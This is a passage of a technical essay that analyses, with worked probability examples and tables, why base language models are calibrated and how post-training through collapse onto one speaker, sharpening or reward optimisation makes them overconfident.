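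The other is that the adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. The difficulty is that an adjustment applies to whole answers, while a model chooses one token at a time. Suppose a model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.7 and should lower it to 0.6. Its answer may begin in three ways:

| First token | Probability | Chance of ending with Canberra | Probability after the adjustment |
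|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.34 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.27 |

The right change to the probability of "The" depends on how often a sentence that begins this way ends with "Canberra". The model therefore needs an estimate of how its sentence will end before it has written more than one word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates at every point in the answer, a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training will find it.

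| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to having no loss-reducing adjustment of the leading class | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no loss-reducing adjustment that is easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a related result |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved only that they are easy to represent |

The model only has to predict its own answers, so it could predict that it will say Canberra 70% of the time without any further evidence about whether Canberra is right. Such a prediction is plausible for a short factual question, but less so for a mathematical problem that takes a page of working, because the final answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. The argument gives no reason to expect calibration in that case, or after training with a different objective such as reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues'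 measurements on released models are broadly consistent with this.

### A weaker condition and its consequence for invented facts

Kalai and colleagues use nearly the same calculation for a different purpose. They divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and group the texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. They multiply the probabilities in this group by a factor $s$ and rescale. This is the adjustment above with $s$ in place of $e^\tau$, so the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is again a calibration gap, the total probability that the model gives the group minus the group's frequency in the training distribution. They call the size of this gap $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, so training should make $\delta$ small in any model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling.

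A small $\delta$ is a much weaker property than a small ECE, because $\delta$ compares only one pair of totals. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a small $\delta$ "a weak form" of calibration in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*.

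Even this weak property implies errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Assuming the training text contains no falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on a base model's errors. If 20% of the birthdays in a large training set appear exactly once, a model with a small $\delta$ should invent birthdays at a rate of at least about 20%. The model has learned that people's birthdays appear in text and what dates look like, but not which date goes with which person.

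The same bound implies a $\delta$ of nearly 0.2 for a model that never invents a birthday, for instance because it writes "I don't know" where the training text has a date. The 2026 version concludes more generally that models trained not to make things up should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Becoming less calibrated against text can therefore be an improvement.

### Calibrated against text, whoever is right

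Imagine that 80% of the authors who mention a goldfish's memory write that it lasts three seconds, which is a myth, and the other 20% write that it lasts for months. The prompt gives no clue about the author. This is the average loss for four probabilities that a model might give the myth:

| Probability of the myth | Average loss | Gap against text | Gap against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
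| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.69 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The myth is never true, so the gap against truth equals the probability the model gives the myth. The loss is lowest when that probability is 0.80, where the model is perfectly calibrated against text. A model that is almost certain of the truth has more than seven times that loss, because it predicts that nearly all authors are right when only one in five is.

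Over a set of questions, calibration against truth depends on how many of the popular answers are myths. Suppose 80% of authors give the same answer to each of 1,000 questions, so the model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 every time. If the popular answer is right on 800 questions and a myth on the other 200, the model is calibrated against truth as well as against text. If the popular answer is right on 950, the model is underconfident by 0.15. If all 1,000 are myths, it is overconfident by 0.8. The average loss is 0.50 in all three cases, so training does not favour the first.

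Training also does not correct the confidence of individual speakers. The loss on a single answer depends only on the total probability $P(y \mid x)$, so two mixtures with the same total have the same loss, however sure or mistaken their speakers are. Longer documents do contain information about individual authors, and a model can lower its loss by learning what each recognisable author tends to write. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument predicts that a model that can tell which dataset a question comes from will be calibrated on each dataset separately. By the same reasoning, a model could be calibrated on the text of each author it can recognise.

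A model that predicts an author's text with perfect calibration still reproduces the author's own errors. Suppose a newspaper columnist writes "I am 90% certain" about every forecast and is right about 60% of them. A model continuing one of her columns has the lowest loss if it gives the words "90% certain" a probability close to 1. Changing her figure to 60%, which would match her record, would raise the model's loss.

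### Why base models can still be calibrated against truth

Base models are nevertheless often well calibrated against truth on benchmarks. A likely reason is that a benchmark prompt looks like part of an answer key, where the answer in the text is also the true one. Nakkiran and colleagues put five correctly answered questions from the dataset before each new one. Training calibrates a model on answer keys for the same reason it does on other text. If answers the model gave a 70% probability matched the key only 60% of the time in its training text, it could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on such pages.

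The goldfish example shows how worked examples can change the prediction. Suppose that, with only the bare question, the model gives a weight of 0.1 to an answer key and 0.9 to ordinary authors. Ordinary authors write the myth with probability 0.8 and the key with probability 0.05. Each worked example is a different question with a popular myth, answered correctly, which has a probability of 0.95 if the page is a key and 0.2 if an ordinary author wrote it. If the answers are independent once we know the type of source, Bayes' rule gives:

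| Worked examples | Weight on the answer key | Probability of the myth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.05 |

The effect is this strong only because most people would get the examples wrong. If ordinary authors answered each example correctly 70% of the time, five correct answers would raise the weight on the key from 0.10 to just 0.34. With ordinary trivia questions, much of the evidence probably has to come from the layout of the page.

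Some results from Kadavath and colleagues fit this explanation. Their large models were typically well calibrated on questions with lettered options, even without worked examples, and five examples improved calibration further. In this format, the models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect open-ended answers to TruthfulQA to behave differently, because its common misconceptions make it unlike the data their theory covers. This expectation is compatible with the lettered-option result if lettered options make the text look enough like an exam that the model gives less weight to speakers who believe the misconceptions.

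But Kadavath and colleagues explain the effect of the format differently. When a model can see the options, its probability isn't split between paraphrases, and each option needs only one token. That would improve calibration whether or not the model recognises an answer key. They also found that replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration significantly worse. The page still looks like an exam, so recognising one doesn't seem to be enough for good calibration. A better test would fill the worked examples with popular mistakes and check whether the model's probabilities move towards the share of people who make them.

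The explanation also assumes that the training text contains enough pages like the benchmark. The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only on the model's training distribution. They suppose that pretraining text is large and varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each benchmark, provided that its questions and the prompt aren't too unusual.

### Are the probabilities shares of a population?

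A base model's 0.6 can sometimes be read to mean that 60% of authors give that answer. This reading is right in the goldfish example, because many people have written about the question, the prompt doesn't specify the author, and the model has learned the proportions. Even there, calibration alone wouldn't show that the model has the right share for each question. If 70% of authors agree on one question and 90% on another, a model that gives both popular answers 0.8 is calibrated across the pair, even though it has the wrong share for each.

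On a benchmark, a probability of 0.6 for C reflects a frequency across questions, where about 60% of all the answers to which the model gives 0.6 agree with the key. It cannot be read as a poll in which 60% of competent answer keys list C, because all competent keys for a question list the same letter.

Kalai and colleagues' birthday example also shows that a calibrated model's probabilities need not match the shares of authors who give each answer, though they don't discuss such shares. They assume error-free text, so everyone who states a particular person's birthday states the same date. A model that has never seen the date may spread its probability evenly over 365 days and still be perfectly calibrated.

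We can still write these predictions as a mixture if we count possible authors with different answers as different speakers. But most of these authors don't exist, and their weights reflect the model's uncertainty about which one is real. Such a mixture doesn't require a crowd of people whose errors happen to overlap by the right amount. Good calibration on a benchmark is therefore evidence that a model predicts answer keys well, but only weak evidence that it averages over people who disagree. A benchmark prompt may even leave the base model with little real disagreement between speakers for post-training to remove.

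## What collapse onto one speaker predicts, and what rival explanations predict

Post-training could make a model overconfident by moving all the weight in its mixture to one confident speaker. In the two-class example, the mixture before this change is calibrated and gives the leading answer a probability of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. Several changes that don't involve speakers would also make a model overconfident, but they would affect its accuracy and discrimination differently.

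### Collapse in the two-class example

Nearly every speaker considered here answers with a flat yes or no. If one of them has all the weight, the model gives her answer a probability of 1 on every question, and its accuracy depends on who she is:

| Who has the weight | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the original mixture) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |
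| A typical speaker | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.330 |
| A speaker who always gives the leading answer | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| An expert | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| A speaker who gives the leading answer with probability 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |

Collapse onto a speaker who is always certain predicts overconfidence, but the amount depends on the speaker and ranges from 0.05 to 0.33 in this table. For any such speaker, the ECE equals the error rate, because confidence is always 1. A post-trained model with an accuracy of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.15 therefore can't have collapsed completely onto such a speaker, since its ECE would be 0.25.

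Collapse onto the speaker in the last row does not harm calibration, because she hedges perfectly. But few people hedge by varying their answers at random. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer will normally write that answer every time and express her doubt, if at all, in words. A model that predicted such a speaker perfectly would give a probability of 1 both to the answer and to the words "I'm 60% sure". Its stated percentages would be calibrated, but its token probabilities would be overconfident by 0.4 on those questions.

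### Who is speaking and what they will say

These calculations assume that the model can predict the chosen speaker's answers with certainty, which doesn't follow from identifying the speaker. Suppose post-training puts all the weight on one all-knowing speaker. The model still has to predict her answers from the evidence it had before. If it has learned how often leading answers are right, it should assign probability 0.9 to her giving the leading answer on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. These are the original mixture's probabilities, so the ECE is still zero, even though the one remaining speaker is certain of everything.

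The exam page from the first section, which was either an answer key or a weak student's work, shows the same thing. The mixture gave C a probability of 0.65, and moving all the weight to the key raises this only to 0.8. Measured by $p(1-p)$, the mixture's uncertainty is 0.228, of which only 0.053 comes from the difference between the two speakers. Collapse removes that part and leaves the model's uncertainty about which answer the key lists. If C is right on 80% of such pages, the collapsed model is calibrated against truth.

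Collapse therefore harms calibration only if the model also gives the speaker's answer a probability near 1. Supervised fine-tuning could teach it to do so. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that when each prompt comes with one target answer, an unconstrained model minimises the loss by giving that answer a probability of 1. If the model sees each example only once, the loss still penalises certainty. A probability of 0.999 on the hard questions gives an average loss of 2.76, compared with 0.67 for a probability of 0.6. After several passes, though, the model can memorise the targets, and the loss on the training examples no longer penalises certainty.

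Reinforcement learning can remove the penalty for certainty even without memorisation. Pretraining compares a prediction with existing text, but reinforcement learning scores the answer the model writes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. On hard questions, a model that gives the leading answer 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and one that always gives it earns 0.6. On easy questions, giving the leading answer 90% of the time earns 0.82, and always giving it earns 0.9. Training therefore favours always giving the leading answer, with an accuracy of 0.75 and a confidence of 1. Collapse onto a speaker who always gives the leading answer would produce the same result, but this explanation doesn't depend on simulated speakers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the narrowing of a model's outputs to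 the objective of maximising expected reward.

An answer also becomes settled once the model has written it. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models usually have no explicit way to tell their own samples from text someone else supplied. A model that samples "yes" with probability 0.6 then predicts the words of someone who has just said yes. If it states a confidence, the figure may reflect how sure such people usually sound. This can inflate the stated percentage, but the probability of sampling "yes" is still 0.6.

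Some evidence suggests that a model can put most of its probability on one answer while retaining information about the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models can describe a distribution of answers in words, but that repeated sampling does not reproduce the distribution because their token probabilities are too concentrated on one answer. The paper studies distributions such as those of survey answers, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration against truth.

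### Sharpening

Sharpening can make a calibrated mixture overconfident without changing the mix of speakers. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of one post-trained model by setting its temperature to 2.5, which would exactly undo sharpening by the power 2.5. For a yes/no question, sharpening raises the odds to that power. A probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.996 (243 to 1), and a probability of 0.6 (1.5 to 1) becomes 0.734 (about 2.76 to 1).

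The leading answer is still the most probable one, so accuracy stays at 0.75. Easy questions still get more confidence than hard ones, so the AUROC stays at 0.70. Only the calibration is worse, with an ECE of 0.115. A temperature of 2.5 raises every probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales, which recovers the original values:

$$\left(\frac{p(y)^{2.5}}{Z}\right)^{1/2.5} \propto\; p(y)$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that made the sharpened probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled again.

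Temperature scaling cannot correct complete collapse, because a confidence of exactly 1 means infinite odds, which stay infinite after any rescaling. A real model would more likely give something like 0.999 to every answer. If it always gives the leading answer and is right 75% of the time, a temperature of 6.3 lowers its confidence from 0.999 to 0.75 and its ECE to zero. But its AUROC is still 0.50, because it gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers. A low ECE after temperature scaling is therefore compatible with both explanations, and the AUROC distinguishes them.

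Partial collapse produces a different pattern. Suppose the speaker who always gives the leading answer gets 90% of the weight and the original mixture keeps 10%. The confidences become 0.99 and 0.96. Easy questions still get slightly more confidence than hard ones, so the AUROC is again 0.70. But the easy questions need a temperature of 2.1 to return to 0.9, while the hard ones need 7.8 to return to 0.6. One temperature can't do both. In the table, the fitted temperature is the one with the lowest average loss:

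| Change to the mixture | Confidence, easy and hard | ECE | AUROC | ECE after one fitted temperature | Brier score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Sharpening by 2.5 | 0.996, 0.734 | 0.115 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 |
| 90% collapse | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.225 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.178 |
| Nearly complete collapse | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.249 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |

A preserved AUROC rules out complete collapse onto a speaker who is always certain, but not partial collapse. A failed repair is evidence against sharpening, though it doesn't by itself establish collapse.

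The result for sharpening is exact only for questions with two options. With three or more, sharpening keeps the order of the answers to each question but can change which question gets more confidence. For example, one question might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and another 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. Sharpening by 2.5 raises the confidence on the first from 0.5 to 0.56 and on the second from 0.45 to 0.63, so the second question now has the higher confidence. A small change in AUROC on a four-option test is therefore compatible with sharpening.

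Free-form answers cause a larger problem. Suppose a model names Canberra in three phrasings with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and writes "Sydney" with probability 0.40, so Canberra leads by 0.60 to 0.40. If training raises each whole string's probability to the power 2.5 and renormalizes, Sydney's probability rises to 0.64, because it isn't divided among phrasings. Sharpening can therefore change a model's accuracy on open questions, so the predictions are clearest for tests with lettered options.

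### Rewards with a penalty for leaving the base model

Preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually include a penalty for moving away from the model with which training began. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $\pi$ and a starting distribution $p$, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

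$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

To find the best $\pi$, define $\pi^*(y) = p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence shows that the quantity to maximise equals

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\bigl[\log Z - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\bigr]$$

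$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal model therefore multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. This adds $\beta\,\Delta r$ to the log odds between two answers, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose the base model favours C over B by 60 to 40 and C has a reward advantage with $\beta\,\Delta r = 2$. Training multiplies the odds of 1.5 by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ to give 11.1, so C's probability rises to 0.92. If C is right on 60% of such questions, the base model was calibrated and the trained model is overconfident by 0.32. If B has the reward advantage instead, and $\beta\,\Delta r$ in its favour is above 0.41, B becomes the more probable answer, so this type of training can change accuracy as well as confidence.

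*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates how narrow the optimum is under common settings. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few possibilities, whether or not speakers are involved. With a penalty weight of 0.001, which is $1/\beta$ in the notation here, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equal answers more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so if one correct answer starts out 15 times as probable as another, it stays 15 times as probable however weak the penalty is. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, and that more computation or better optimisation wouldn't prevent it. On this account, the training objective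 is enough to explain extreme confidence.

### When reward optimisation amounts to sharpening

Sharpening by a power $\gamma$ multiplies the log-odds by $\gamma$, whereas a reward adds $\beta\,\Delta r$ to them. The two are the same when the reward advantage $\Delta r$ is proportional to the base model's log-odds. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the case where the reward is exactly the base model's own log-probability, $r(y) = \log p(y)$. The optimal distribution is then proportional to $p(y)^{1+\beta}$.

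Human preferences can have a similar effect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the reward difference between two answers is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters split 60 to 40 between C and B, just as the base model does, the optimum multiplies the log-odds by $1 + \beta$. With $\beta = 1$, C gets a probability of 0.69. This happens without anyone making an error, because the calculation counts the 60% majority twice, once in the base model and once in the reward. Without any penalty, even a majority of 51 to 49 would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues show that the distortion persists even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

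Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that raters also prefer familiar text. They model the reward as true usefulness plus $\alpha \log p(y)$, so that among equally useful answers the optimum is proportional to $p(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}$. They estimated $\alpha$ as 0.57 and 0.65 by comparing helpfulness ratings with probabilities from two base models, using 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. With the lower value, a penalty weight of 0.38 would produce the power 2.5, but a weight of 0.001 would produce 571. These conversions are rough, because the estimates use average log-probabilities per token. The sharpening result also assumes that the answers are equally useful, which isn't true of right and wrong exam options unless the raters can't tell them apart.

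A reward for being correct approximates sharpening too. Suppose the model can't tell which of the hard questions have unusual answers. On those questions, the leading answer earns 0.6 on average and the other earns 0.4, an advantage of 0.2. On easy questions, the advantage is 0.8. The advantage grows with the base model's confidence, much as the log-odds do. In the following table, the strength of training in the last two rows makes them comparable with sharpening by 2.5:

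| What the reward favours | Added to the log-odds, easy and hard | Confidence, easy and hard | ECE after one fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading answer, by a fixed amount | 2, 2 | 0.985, 0.917 | 0.09 |
| Correct answers ($\beta = 3$) | 2.4, 0.6 | 0.990, 0.732 | 0.01 |
| Answers in proportion to the base model's log-odds | 3.3, 0.6 | 0.996, 0.734 | 0 |

All three leave the AUROC at 0.70. Scaling by a single temperature fully corrects the third and almost fully corrects the second, but it fails on the first, which is corrected by subtracting 2 from the log-odds. The success of temperature scaling therefore doesn't show that training literally sharpened the model, and its failure doesn't rule out reward optimisation.

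These formulas describe the optimum on prompts that training covers. Much preference data compares whole responses, and the formulas don't determine what happens to the probabilities of the answer letters on an exam that training never used. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the excessive preference for one response generalises to a preference for one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. This claim about generalisation needs separate evidence.

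### Rewards for speakers and rewards for answers

The KL formula also shows how reward optimisation and collapse overlap. Write the base distribution as a mixture with weights $w_a$ and speakers' distributions $p_a(y)$, and let $Z_a = \sum_y p_a(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \sum_a \frac{w_a Z_a}{Z} \cdot \frac{p_a(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z_a}$$

The first fraction is the new weight of speaker $a$, which grows if her answers tend to earn high rewards. The second is her new distribution over answers. Training on rewards can therefore change both the weight of each speaker and how she answers.

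If the reward depends only on the speaker's manner, it changes the weights but not what each speaker answers. Suppose that pages in the style of the answer key have an advantage of $\beta\,\Delta r = 2$ over pages in the style of the weak student. The weight on the key rises from 0.7 to 0.95, and the probability of C rises from 0.65 to 0.77 but can't exceed 0.8, however strong the reward becomes. If the reward instead gives the same advantage to answer C, its probability rises to 0.93 and approaches 1 as the reward grows. Rewarding the model for sounding like an expert can therefore collapse the mixture onto that speaker while preserving the model's uncertainty about what the expert would say, whereas rewarding particular answers can remove that uncertainty.

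### A reward for confident wording

Raters may also prefer answers that sound sure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that a preference model, which predicts raters' choices, may amplify a weak association in its training data between a surface feature and those choices. Confident wording could be such a feature. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhou and others, which found that language models tend not to express uncertainty. That finding fits the hypothesis but doesn't identify the cause.

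Suppose a base model hedges on 10% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and that within each class hedging is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the wording and gives a flat statement an advantage of $\beta\,\Delta r = 2$ over a hedged one. Hedging then falls to about 1% on easy questions and 17% on hard ones. If we treat a flat statement as high confidence and a hedge as low confidence, the AUROC of the wording falls from 0.60 to 0.53. The probabilities of yes and no don't change, because the reward is the same for either answer.

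This explanation therefore predicts that a model's prose would sound too sure while its token probabilities for lettered options stayed calibrated. If the token probabilities are overconfident too, a preference for confident wording can't be the whole explanation, unless its effects spread from wording to the choice of answer. The prose alone wouldn't distinguish this explanation from collapse, since both would produce an Assistant that sounds certain.

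### Comparing supervised and preference fine-tuning

Collapse predicts that supervised fine-tuning should already cause much of the miscalibration if its examples all show one confident character. Preference fine-tuning could then strengthen the same character. If a model stays calibrated after learning to write as the Assistant from examples, and becomes overconfident only after preference fine-tuning, a change of speaker is unlikely to be the main cause.

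The other explanations predict more damage from preference fine-tuning than from supervised fine-tuning because the two have different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence with the examples' distribution first and the model's second. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that this heavily penalises a model for giving very little probability to answers that occur in the examples. If 10% of the examples give a minority answer and the model gives it only 0.1%, the divergence is 0.37, and it grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. Reward training has no such penalty for giving little probability to answers that receive less reward.

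The contrast between the methods isn't absolute. Huang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can sharpen a model if its examples are the model's own most probable samples. If a model gives its leading answer to a hard question a 60% probability, and someone draws five answers and keeps the most probable one, the leading answer appears in 99% of the resulting examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its target. It also cites work in which some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference fine-tuning. Diversity isn't the same as calibration, but these results make it risky to infer the cause from the name of the training stage.

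### Changing the speaker

Another test is to ask the post-trained model to answer as someone else. If the problem is the Assistant's weight, a prompt that clearly specifies a different speaker should reduce that weight and change the model's confidence. If the problem is sharpening that applies to all text, the model should be too confident about every speaker. The test needs a speaker whose answers the model would predict with appropriate uncertainty, because replacing one dogmatic character with another would tell us little.

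The test also has to keep the chat format. Post-training may have sharpened the model's probabilities only in conversations, which are what it trained on. Calibration might then improve when the prompt looks like a page from an exam, even if the Assistant character did not contribute to the miscalibration. Changing the character within a conversation separates the effect of the character from the effect of the format better than removing the conversation does.

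A negative result would also be ambiguous. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a change in the Assistant persona from damage to a model's ability to simulate distinct characters. Collapse as defined here moves weight to one speaker and leaves the others available. If training has also damaged the representations of other speakers, a prompt can't bring them back, and the result would look like sharpening. Dierking and colleagues similarly distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability, which is the ability to express another view on request. They find both after training models towards one side of a disagreement.

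The table's predictions are for questions with lettered options, except where it mentions wording. It separates collapse in which the answer is settled from collapse in which the model is still uncertain what the speaker will say.

| | Collapse, answer settled | Collapse, answer uncertain | Sharpening | Reward with a KL penalty | Reward for confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches the speaker's | Matches the model's best prediction of the speaker | Unchanged | Changes if the reward reverses the order of answers | Unchanged |
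| Discrimination | 0.50 if collapse is complete; can survive partial collapse | Depends on how well the model predicts the speaker | Unchanged with two options, nearly so with more | Unchanged in the examples above; otherwise depends on the reward | Unchanged for letters; falls for wording |
| Repair by one temperature | Can lower ECE but can't restore lost discrimination | Unnecessary if the predictions are calibrated | Complete | Complete if reward advantages are proportional to base log-odds | Unnecessary for letters; can't restore missing hedges |
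| Changing the speaker | Reduces overconfidence if the new speaker's answers are uncertain and the model can still simulate them | Changes predictions to fit the new speaker | Leaves overconfidence in place | Helps if the reward acted on the Assistant's manner; may not if it acted on answers | Restores hedging if the effect is specific to the Assistant |
| Supervised or preference fine-tuning | Either, if it teaches one confident character | Neither need cause harm | Mainly preference fine-tuning, or supervised training on the model's most probable samples | Preference fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Mainly preference fine-tuning |

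## Released models compared before and after post-training

Post-trained models usually give overconfident probabilities, but their confidence still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with complete collapse onto a speaker who is always certain, and fits sharpening, reward optimisation and partial collapse better. One reported result, a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.51, seems to support complete collapse, but it probably comes from a selected set of answers.

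### The first measurements

Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison in a paper mainly about base models. They tested a version of their own model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of raters' preferences. Its calibration curves were very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 brought the curves for three tests close to the diagonal.

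One temperature worked for all three tests, whereas a nearly collapsed model would need a different temperature at each level of accuracy. For example, a model that gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.999 on every two-option question would need a temperature of 3.1 to be calibrated on a test where it was right 90% of the time, 6.3 at 75%, and 17 at 60%. If the three tests differed in difficulty, the shared temperature is evidence against that kind of collapse and for something close to sharpening. Kadavath and colleagues also mention an earlier result on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model sharpened by a lower temperature.

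They describe this as a quick experiment, and it covered only calibration curves. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature setting can correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of calibration plots for the same subset of MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. The ECE is 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The plots include the model's confidence in all four options, not only its top choice. Many options have a probability near zero and are almost always wrong, which keeps the average gap small, so these figures aren't comparable with an ECE for top answers alone.

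Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, but its calibration got worse. Sharpening would have this effect on lettered options, and so would a collapse onto a speaker who always gives the leading answer. OpenAI published no AUROC or fitted temperature that could distinguish the two.

### Open answers in 650 evaluations

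Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They prompted the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

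Each model answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the answers were grouped by meaning. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and it counted as right if that group matched the reference answer. Every prompt included five worked examples, but the post-trained models also received explicit formatting instructions, so the prompts were similar but not identical.

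Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend with size for open answers.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically toward overconfidence. An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate, and equals it if all 50 samples agree on every question. Apart from this limit, accuracy and calibration error had little relation among the overconfident models.

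Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition in their argument that a model must be able to predict its own answers before it starts to write. They added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained these weights to produce each model's eventual answers to GSM8K problems directly. The models that learned this easily were well calibrated. Calibration was poor when the models used step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

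### Underconfidence after step-by-step reasoning

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Suppose 60% of the samples reach the right answer and the other 40% give various wrong answers. The model's confidence is 0.6, but its most common answer is right nearly every time.

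This underconfidence isn't evidence that the model is averaging over authors. It resembles the case of a group of speakers with independent errors, whose average is underconfident because their mistakes rarely coincide, but a single careful author can also make a different mistake in each attempt.

Post-training did not always turn the base models' underconfidence into overconfidence. The post-trained models that reasoned step by step were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 but still underconfident on GSM8K. A model that had collapsed onto one speaker with a fixed answer to every question would always have a confidence of 1, so it couldn't be underconfident. Sharpening can leave a model underconfident if the base model was underconfident enough.

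### The Mistral-7B line

Nakkiran and colleagues were able to examine the stages of post-training separately in one set of models. They compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without first building a reward model. Its loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the model at the start of DPO.

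The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were both better calibrated. The supervised model had already learned to write as an assistant, so this result is evidence against the idea that learning to do so is enough to cause the overconfidence. The result is compatible with a collapse in which the model still doesn't know what the Assistant will answer.

The result agrees with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining and DPO does not. But it comes from a single line of models, and the supervised stage used only one set of conversations. Supervised training that repeats each example many times could still harm calibration more.

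### Twenty-two thousand factual questions

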